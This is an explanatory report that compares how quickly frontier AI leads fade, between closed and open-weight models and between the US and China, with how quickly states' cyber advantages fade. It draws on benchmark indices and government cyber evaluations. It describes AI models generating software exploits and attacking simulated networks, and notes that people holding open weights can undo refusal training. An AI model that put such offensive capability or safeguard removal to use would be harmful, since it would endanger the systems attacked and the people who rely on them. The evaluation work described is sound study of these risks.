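# How fast frontier AI leads fade, compared with cyber advantage

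## What a frontier lead is and what a cyber advantage is

A frontier lead is the difference in capability between the leading AI developer's best model and a named rival's best model. A cyber advantage is a state's ability to break into computers through flaws that the computers' owners do not know about or have not fixed. Both are very valuable but tend to fade.

A model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Its developer sets these numbers by training the model on large amounts of text, code and other data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. The date matters because the most capable models change often. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counts 17 models that took the top place between February 2024 and June 2026.

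The parameters, or weights, of a closed model stay on machines that the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that a developer that publishes the weights can no longer monitor use, ban a user or withdraw the model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection, since people who have the weights can often undo it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that nobody can recall weights after release. So once an open-weight model reaches some level of capability, that level stays available to anyone with the hardware to run it, including rival states and criminals.

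Comparisons of released models can also understate the real lead. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

### Points and months

Researchers measure AI capability by counting how many questions or tasks a model gets right in a fixed set, called a benchmark. A single benchmark covers a narrow range of skills and stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it. A capability index addresses these problems by fitting one score to a model's results on many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on more than 50. Its scale is arbitrary, set by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A difference of 8 points is roughly the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months later.

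The same lead can also be stated in time, as a lag, which is the number of months since the leader reached the rival's current level. For example, in scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored a little over 159, so the lead was just under 8 points. The leaders had passed 151.6 in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released on 13 November, fell short of that score, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five days later, beat it. The lag was therefore a little over five months.

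That figure is less certain than it looks. Each score is uncertain by several points, and the figure also depends on how close a rival must come to count as having caught up. Epoch's own average for early 2026 is four months under a lenient rule and six under a strict one.

Converting points into months requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer). The rate for models without this ability is about 6 points a year. Eight points are about seven months of progress at the faster rate and sixteen at the slower one. (The April example came out at five months because the frontier climbs in jumps, and a straight line smooths them out.)

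If progress stops, a lead measured in months keeps growing while the same lead measured in points stays fixed. Suppose both sides halt on the same day, 8 points and five months apart. A year later the difference is still 8 points, but the leader passed the rival's level seventeen months ago, so the lag has more than tripled although neither side has moved. Points are therefore the safer unit for thinking about an agreement to stop. Months are more useful while everyone keeps advancing. AISI uses them this way, treating the lag of open-weight models as the time defenders have to prepare before today's best hacking capabilities may become available without safeguards.

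### Exploits and the capacity to make them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the maker did not intend, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the maker's repair. Ablon and Bogart (2017) define a zero-day vulnerability as one for which no fix is publicly available, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. The name refers to the number of days the maker has known about the flaw. A zero-day exploit is valuable because it works against targets that install every update. Against less careful targets, an attacker can often use flaws that were patched long ago.

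According to Epoch AI, finding a weakness and designing an exploit for it are separate abilities, and an attacker needs both. Repair also happens in stages, because the vendor has to write a fix and then get it onto users' machines. In between, the fix itself can show an attacker where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, includes an October 2026 report on this interval. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

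A state's stock is the exploits it keeps secret for later use. Its capacity to produce new ones is separate and much harder to measure. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, divides what a military cyber command needs into people, exploits, a toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure. More than 40 states have publicly set up such a command, and Smeets thinks observers badly underrate the time and money it takes to make one effective. According to an American University review of Smeets's book *No Shortcuts*, Smeets puts people first because operations depend on talented individuals who use the exploits and tools.

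Two hypothetical states show why the distinction matters. One has bought twenty exploits but employs nobody who could find another. The other has three exploits and a hundred good researchers. The first has the larger stock, but if vendors fixed all of these flaws next week, it would have no exploits and no way to find more, while the second would have lost some months of work.

AI has a similar split, in which a trained model is a stock, and the researchers, computing hardware, data and know-how used to build the next model are production capacity. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets very little of the capacity that produced it.

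### Depletion and relative decay

Suppose an intelligence agency can read messages on a popular phone by exploiting a flaw in the operating system. The phone's maker, unaware of the agency, finds the flaw during a routine review and fixes it. The exploit then stops working on every phone that installs the update. This is depletion, the loss of an asset because it no longer works. The loss doesn't depend on what exploits other states have.

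Hall and Rowe write in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that a cyberweapon is effective only while the flaw it exploits still exists. They disagree with writers who conclude that such a weapon is good for a single use because the victim will then patch. The victim first has to detect the attack, work out which flaw the attacker used, take the weapon apart to learn how to recognise it, and then produce and install a repair. Each step takes time, and some victims never detect the attack. An exploit can also last for years if its holder keeps it secret. The exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after discovery.

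GPT-5 lost its advantage in another way, through relative decay. This is the loss of an advantage because rivals improve while the asset works as well as before. GPT-5 topped the ECI with 150 points on its release in August 2025 and stayed on top for 61 days. By June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, had nearly 153 points in Epoch AI's scores, and the leading model had more than 161. GPT-5 could still write the same programs and solve the same problems as on the day it came out.

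A cyber advantage can also shrink without being depleted, unlike the one in the phone example. If a second state discovers the same flaw, the agency's exploit works as well as before, but the agency is no longer the only one to have it. Ablon and Bogart report an argument from the American debate over secret flaws that if both sides hold the same flaws, neither has much reason to keep them private, because secrecy leaves a state's own citizens exposed and gives it nothing its adversary lacks.

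How long a cyberweapon lasts also depends on who owns it and whom it targets. In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets argues that cyberweapons differ from other weapons, in kind as well as degree, in how temporary their ability to cause harm is. Smeets explains this by technical factors, namely the type of flaw, the attacker's access and the payload (the code that does the damage), and by the characteristics of the attacker and defender. Smeets concludes that the short life of cyberweapons favours great powers. The distinction between stock and capacity suggests one reason, which is that states able to replace the weapons they lose suffer least from losing them.

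### Three leads that are easy to confuse

"The AI lead" may mean one company's lead over another, closed models' lead over open-weight ones, or the United States' lead over China, and each fades at its own rate.

The lead changes hands quickly between companies. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, and the models that have led since then have stayed ahead for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. These figures track models, and a company can replace its own leading model with a newer one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company stayed ahead for more than six months.

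The lead of closed models over open-weight ones matters for misuse because it determines how long a developer can control who uses a capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates this lead at less than a year, and most of the recent measurements fall between four and seven months.

Governments care most about the United States' lead over China. Epoch AI estimated that this lead averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to fourteen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lead might be up to nine months as of late November 2026.

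The American lead over China is distinct from closed models' lead over open-weight ones, though the two look similar in the data because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, for example, is Chinese but available only through a paid interface, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is American and free to download. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights, open-weight models would soon fall further behind, but the gap between the two countries would not necessarily change.

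The seven-week and seven-month figures also measure different things, so they don't show that companies lose their leads four times as fast as countries do. Seven weeks is how long a model leads before any developer does better, often only slightly. Seven months is how long Chinese developers take to reach a level that American developers have already passed. A seven-month lag doesn't mean that the lead will end in seven months. Every model at the top of the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, although rivals kept overtaking those models. A given level of capability stays exclusive for some months, but the leader can stay ahead for as long as it has the capacity to keep renewing its lead.

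How fast an advantage fades affects what a leader might agree to. A freeze is an agreement that stops both sides at their present capability levels, and evasion is secretly continuing work that an agreement forbids. A leader who expects rivals to catch up might welcome a freeze, since it would preserve an advantage that is about to disappear. The same leader might refuse a freeze, or sign it and cheat, because the few months of advantage are the only time to gain something from it. States have dealt with perishable cyber advantages for longer than with frontier leads, but their experience is a guide only to the extent that the two are alike. Do the two advantages fade in the same way, and does a short-lived advantage make its holder more or less willing to accept limits?

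## Lags measured with public benchmark indices

Most estimates of how fast a frontier lead fades come from the public benchmark scores of released models. Nearly all of them compare open-weight models with closed ones. The published lags for 2026 range from about two months to about six. They vary partly because the indices include different tests and partly because researchers define catching up differently.

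### From test results to a lag

Epoch AI describes the ECI through a curve for each benchmark. The curve shows what score to expect on that benchmark from a model of any given capability, and it has the S-shape that statisticians call logistic:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(C - D)}}$$

Here C is the model's ECI, D is the ECI at which a model scores 50% on the benchmark, and k sets how steep the curve is. On a benchmark with a steep curve, models go from failing most questions to solving most of them within a few points of ECI. Epoch AI only scores models that have results on at least four benchmarks.

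Epoch AI used the scores to calculate a lag for each of the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and published the average. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far, then found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date.

Every score depends on which test results happen to be in the collection, so Epoch AI defines "significantly" using the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result would change with different data. It repeatedly draws a new collection at random from the old one, with some results appearing several times and others not at all, and refits the whole index each time. The open-weight model counts as having plausibly caught up with a past leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits.

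Each comparison uses scores from a single refit, because the models share much of their error. In the May 2026 scores, Kimi K2.6 has 151.60 points (interval 148.44 to 159.28) and Gemini 3 Pro has 153.45 (150.79 to 161.36). Both intervals extend about three points below the score and about eight above it, which suggests that a refit raising one of these models usually raises the other too. Two intervals can therefore overlap widely even when one model scores higher in nearly every refit.

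The 5% rule favors open-weight models. A model that scored below a past leader in 94 of 100 refits would still count as level with it. This lenient rule gives an average lag of four months for early 2026. The strict rule, which requires the open-weight model's score to be higher than the old leader's, gives six. The average gap in points doesn't depend on how ties are treated, because it is based on the leader's score minus the best open-weight score on each day. It was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

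Epoch AI published an earlier calculation in October 2025, covering the period from January 2023. It gave a headline lag of three months (more exactly 3.5, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3) and a gap of 7 points (interval 0 to 14). For each score that both kinds of model had reached, it measured how much later the open-weight models got there, then averaged over scores instead of days. Averaging by day gives a lot of weight to long stretches without a new open-weight release, while averaging by score gives more weight to scores that the frontier passed in a big jump. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the methods differ and the old interval easily contains the new figure.

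The October average also covers lags of very different lengths. DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4 came out. When Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, it was about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, which had come out a month earlier. The lag was negligible until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

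Both averages may understate the real gap, because closed developers hold back some models and because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

### Why one gap can be four, five or eight months

Kimi K2.6 shows how much the counting matters. From GPT-5 onwards, these models each set a new record in Epoch AI's May 2026 scores:

| Model | Release | ECI | Months before Kimi K2.6 |
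|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.63 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 | (three days after) |

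The fairer figure for Kimi K2.6's lag is five months, counted from Gemini 3 Pro. Counting from GPT-5, the famous model it had just passed, would give more than eight months, but Kimi K2.6 had also passed GPT-5 Pro.

The four-month figure treats Kimi K2.6 as statistically tied with any model it beats in at least 5% of the refits, and counts the lag from the last day on which the leader was not significantly better. If Kimi K2.6 ties with Gemini 3 Pro but not with GPT-5.2 Pro, that day is 10 December 2025, the day before GPT-5.2 Pro came out, and the lag is 4.3 months. If it also ties with GPT-5.2 Pro, the count starts on 4 February and the lag is two and a half months.

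The lag also depends on the day it is measured. On 19 April 2026 no open-weight model had reached GPT-5's score, so without any allowance for ties the lag was more than eight months. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, and the lag fell to five months. It then grew by a day each day and had passed six months by 28 May. Any average of the lag over time therefore depends on how often open-weight developers release models, as well as on how good those models are.

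Small revisions to the scores can change the measured lag just as much. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, had 149.94 points in May, just under GPT-5, which put it eight months behind. In the scores that Epoch AI published in July, it has 150.67 points, which is above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The earliest closed model with a higher score is now Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag falls to 4.6 months.

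The frontier hardly moved between August and November 2025, then rose by more than three points in a day. When the frontier is flat, a tiny difference in score changes the measured lag by months, while a difference of several points across a jump may not change it at all. A single model's lag is therefore a poor guide unless the frontier was rising steadily around that model's score. Averages over many days or many models are more reliable.

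### The pace of the frontier

GPT-5.5 scored 8.22 points higher than GPT-5 and came out eight and a half months later, a gain of just under one point a month. With GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same day as GPT-5.5, the gain is 1.1 points a month.

Progress was faster over other periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart by definition of the scale and were released less than fourteen months apart, a rate of about 1.5 points a month. A trend line from Epoch AI puts the pace after April 2024 at roughly 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, up from about 8 points a year before that date. Epoch AI sees a similar but smaller acceleration, of 40% in October 2024, in data from METR, a research organisation that measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete take humans. One point a month is thus a fair round number for the months after GPT-5, but a little low for the last two years as a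 whole.

The frontier's pace provides a check on the figures for early 2026. At one point a month, the frontier would take eight months to cover an average gap of 8 points, and at 1.25 points a month it would take about six and a half. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of six months without an allowance for ties. The allowance lowers Epoch AI's main estimate to four months. In two months at this pace, the frontier gains two points or slightly more, which is roughly how far an open-weight model can trail a past leader and still count as tied with it.

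Open-weight models that are "four months behind" may therefore need a good deal longer than four months to match today's best score outright.

### How long one model stays on top

GPT-4 led the ECI for a year. The lead then changed 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the newer changes come faster but bring smaller gains.

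Some changes of leader involve almost no improvement. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by 0.21 points, far inside the margin of error. In the May scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks with 156.63. In the July scores it has 155.07, less than GPT-5.3 Codex had two weeks earlier, so on those scores it never led. Counting only changes with a significant improvement would give fewer leaders and longer leads.

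Seven weeks is also about the time between releases. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since coding agents became the main use of frontier models, compared with every 213 and 120 days in the analysis's two earlier periods. If developers release a slightly better model every seven weeks, each model will hold first place for about seven weeks, whether or not any developer's underlying advantage has changed.

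The same reasoning makes GPT-4's year in the lead look less remarkable. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI built GPT-4's successors, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. The first version of GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, has no score in Epoch AI's table, but the April 2024 version scores 127.64 against GPT-4's 125.96. If the November version was also better than GPT-4, OpenAI surpassed its own model in less than eight months, though rivals still took the full year.

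Time at the top, then, is mostly a measure of how crowded the frontier is.

### The position in December 2026

The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, meant to compare models across years. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted back from the day the weights became public to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. This method makes no allowance for ties.

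Most of the lags at release fall between two and six months. Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days. The best open-weight model in early December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model had been released by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. By then the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368.

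Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December and scored 323 points, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. Ergo was about three months behind the leading Chinese open-weight model, although American companies had the best closed models.

Raschka's lags at release are the low points of the sawtooth, which is one reason they look shorter than an average over all days. The choice of index makes a larger difference. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied almost the same rule to another index from the same firm, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Three of the models in that calculation also have ECI scores, so it is possible to apply the rule to both:

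| Open-weight model | Lag on the Intelligence Index, from yaroslavvb | Lag on the ECI, same rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 9.8 months | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |

The two indices show the lag moving in opposite directions. Between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026, it fell by more than half on the Intelligence Index and at least doubled on the ECI. Part of this difference comes from the fragility already described. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 0.27 points below GPT-5, and with one more point its lag on the ECI would have been about five months. GLM-5.2's results are harder to explain this way, because it is level with GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index but 3.5 points behind it on the ECI.

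yaroslavvb gives a likely reason for the long lag of DeepSeek V3. The current version of the Intelligence Index consists of today's hard tests, so older models get low scores and their order near the bottom is noisy. Among old models, a small error in the order can again be worth many months. The ECI has older and easier benchmarks too, which makes it better suited to 2024. For 2026 it is less obvious which index to prefer. Someone who cares about long tasks with tools might reasonably choose the newer tests, on which the open-weight models look closer.

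Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap between closed and open-weight models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at five points on 1 September, smaller than the average in early 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also fitted its own trend to METR's data on the length of tasks models can handle, and found a lag of 4.4 months. In that fit, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore 0.8 of a doubling, which means the leading closed model handles tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model does.

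### Whether catching up is getting faster

Cloutier and colleagues claim that with each generation, open-weight models take half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that began it. They divide the history into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). For each era, they chose tests that developers cared about at the time, scaled the scores so that the best result on each test was 100, and averaged them. They argue against using a single set of benchmarks for all years because each benchmark only distinguishes between models of its own period.

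In the first era, Llama 2-70B started at 39.9 points, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had 75.7. Open-weight models closed that gap only in July 2024, with Llama 3.1-405B. The reasoning era started with o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 came within 12.1 points, and its May 2025 update closed the gap eight and a half months after o1-preview's release. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months.

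The lag fell from 8.5 months to either 4.8, which is close to a halving, or 6, which is a cut of less than a third, depending on which model is taken to have opened the agentic era. Cloutier and colleagues mostly use Claude Opus 4.5, because experts found it the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 did better on the paper's own tests. Using the weaker model gives the shorter lag because it is easier to catch up with. With three eras, the series has only two steps, so even two exact halvings would be weak evidence of a trend.

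The ECI offers a rough check, with GPT-4 standing in for the first era. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, Llama 3.1-405B was the first open-weight model to score above GPT-4, after 16 months. DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview after 4.3 months, which agrees with the 130 days Raschka found for DeepSeek-R1 on a different index. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, the same lag as in the SemiAnalysis tests. On the ECI, the lag therefore fell from 16 months for GPT-4 to 4.3 months for o1-preview, and was no shorter for Claude Opus 4.5.

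This check has its own weakness, because the result depends on which models are chosen as targets. If the target for the reasoning era is the full o1 of December 2024, the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 falls just short, and an open-weight model from Alibaba first passed it in July 2025, about seven months after its release. A drop in the lag from seven months to under five would be some acceleration. But if the target for the agentic era is GPT-5.2, the ECI shows no catch-up within six months, since GLM-5.2 was still a point short in Epoch AI's July scores.

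These results are consistent with the slightly wider average that Epoch AI found in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues measure the lag after a breakthrough, when it is longest, while Epoch AI averages over good and bad periods. Even if the lag after each breakthrough shrinks, the average can stay the same if breakthroughs come more often, and releases do come more often. SemiAnalysis also describes the gap as moving in cycles, widening when a closed developer finds something new and narrowing as the others work out what it did.

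Mozilla's fit is the best evidence that the gap is still closing. The length of the tasks that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. That is a long extrapolation, particularly because a new method at a closed developer could reopen the gap, as o1-preview did weeks after Llama 3.1-405B had closed it.

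Catching up appears to have become much faster between 2023 and early 2025. Since then, the lag seems to have varied by a few months without a clear trend. A developer estimating how long its current capabilities will remain exclusive could reasonably plan for two to six months, or possibly eight if its rivals miss a release. These estimates apply only to what the public indices measure. Cloutier and colleagues still use Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although they think Kimi K3 may score higher on their own tests.

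## Lags measured with held-out and cyber tests

Developers can read the questions in a public benchmark, so a model's score can rise without the model becoming more capable. The questions and answers may end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. A developer may also train on many tasks that resemble the test, or keep adjusting the model until its score goes up. A held-out test avoids most of this because its makers keep the questions private.

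Switching from public to private test questions lengthens the measured lag only if open-weight developers gained more than closed developers from seeing the public ones. If both gained equally, the switch would lower everyone's scores and leave the lag roughly the same. Open-weight developers plausibly do gain more, because the large closed developers have many business customers whose everyday use reveals where a model fails. Developers with fewer customers have to rely more on benchmark scores.

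A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks suggests that open-weight models lag much further behind closed models on private benchmarks than on public ones. They were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The comparison sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each threshold. It uses about 110 of these intervals. In both groups of benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. The two groups have no tests in common, which makes the trend more credible.

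Several known errors would make the lag measured on private benchmarks too long. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and some closed developers may have seen ARC-AGI questions when testers sent them to their models. Either would raise closed models' scores. Testers also often run Chinese models through third-party hosts to keep the questions from the developer, and a faulty installation can make a model look worse than it is. All three benchmarks in the reasoning category, where the lag was longest, are private, so part of the difference may come from the skill tested rather than secrecy.

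### DeepSeek V4 Pro's eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put the model about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI ran the model on servers it controlled and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results, so a hosting fault is unlikely to explain the lag.

CAISI's method is based on item response theory, which is used in educational testing to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the students are models and the questions are benchmark tasks. The probability that a model solves a task follows the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, except that the steepness doesn't vary between tasks. CAISI therefore treats all tasks as equally good at telling strong models from weak ones.

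On CAISI's published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. For a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, these scores imply a 76% chance of success for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

CAISI's closest match for DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's results show where the disagreement comes from:

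| Test | Skill | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Security puzzles | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
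| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is ahead of Opus 4.6 or within five points of it on six of the nine tests. It trails by 14 to 17 points on the other three, none of which DeepSeek included in its report. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make the model look bad.

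Two of the three tests are at least partly private, but secrecy may not be the reason they show a larger lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro is 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on public software tasks and 16 behind on private ones. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, shows the same pattern, with 73% on the public software test and 41% on the private one. The three tests are also the hardest in the set. On the other six, even GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by at most seven points, so those tests could hardly reveal a lag whether their questions were secret or not. The ECI, which uses a different mix of tests, gives a similar lag of 8.5 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

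The main objection to CAISI's method is that the result depends heavily on a few tests. CAISI weights five domains equally, but cyber and abstract reasoning have only one test each among the nine in the table, so the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly carry half the weight. CAISI also ran only part of the cyber test on this model and estimated the full score from that sample. Another objection is to CAISI's budgets, which it sets in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', and it names the token budget as one likely reason. These choices matter more than statistical error, which is 28 points either way on DeepSeek V4 Pro's score, or only about half a month of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

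A second evaluation shows how much the choice of tests can affect the measured lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on each of the seven non-cyber tests they both took, yet CAISI matched them to closed OpenAI models released four months apart. GLM-5.2 did better in cyber, but CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro was weak. The fall from an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six months for GLM-5.2 is therefore poor evidence that the gap narrowed in the spring of 2026.

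### The British cyber study

On cyber skills alone, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. AISI reached a similar result in July 2026 using two kinds of test.

The first test had 70 tasks, each on a particular skill such as finding flaws in a program or breaking a cipher. Of these, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit people with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four experience levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

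The second test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must carry out a 32-step attack without human help. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier.

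AISI's lag of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but understates DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag. In earlier internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI found a lag of six to ten months. This narrowing contrasts with the comparison of 17 benchmarks, in which the general lag has grown since January 2025. Both findings can be right, because a model can catch up in one skill while falling behind in others. AISI's 2026 figure comes from only two models, and AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks.

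The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models being compared always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

The price of one Opus run on the network would thus pay for about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Extra runs help on tasks that a model solves occasionally, but much less if it gets stuck at the same step every time. A lag measured with equal token budgets can therefore overstate the gap for an attacker with a fixed amount of money.

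### Kimi K3 and the meaning of catching up

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's release and used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University.

ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. It tests whether a model can turn these flaws into working exploits, not whether it can find them. The model earns credit for each of 16 milestones it reaches. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run whatever instructions the attacker chooses.

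Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The difference in final results was larger. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Zero successes in 41 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, still far below the leading models' rate of about half. Because the percentage scores include credit for partial progress, they understate how far Kimi K3 trails in producing finished exploits.

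On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. One of Kimi K3's ten runs completed the whole attack, so the other nine stopped at about step 15 on average. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

These results give very different lags depending on what counts as catching up. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model of any kind to complete the network, in April 2026. Kimi K3 caught up in about three months if a single success is enough, but it had not caught up if the standard is succeeding as often as the leaders do.

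UK AISI and CAISI did not give a lag in months. They call the evaluation preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score has a wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone. They tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, so the comparison measures what the models can do. The public versions of the American models would give an attacker less help.

### GLM-5.3 and Epoch AI's cyber index

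Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) covered Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in August, before its weights were public. Two months later, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry with Jaeho Lee for Epoch AI, estimated the lag more precisely. GLM-5.3 had the highest cyber score of any open-weight model, and closed models had reached that level six to seven months earlier.

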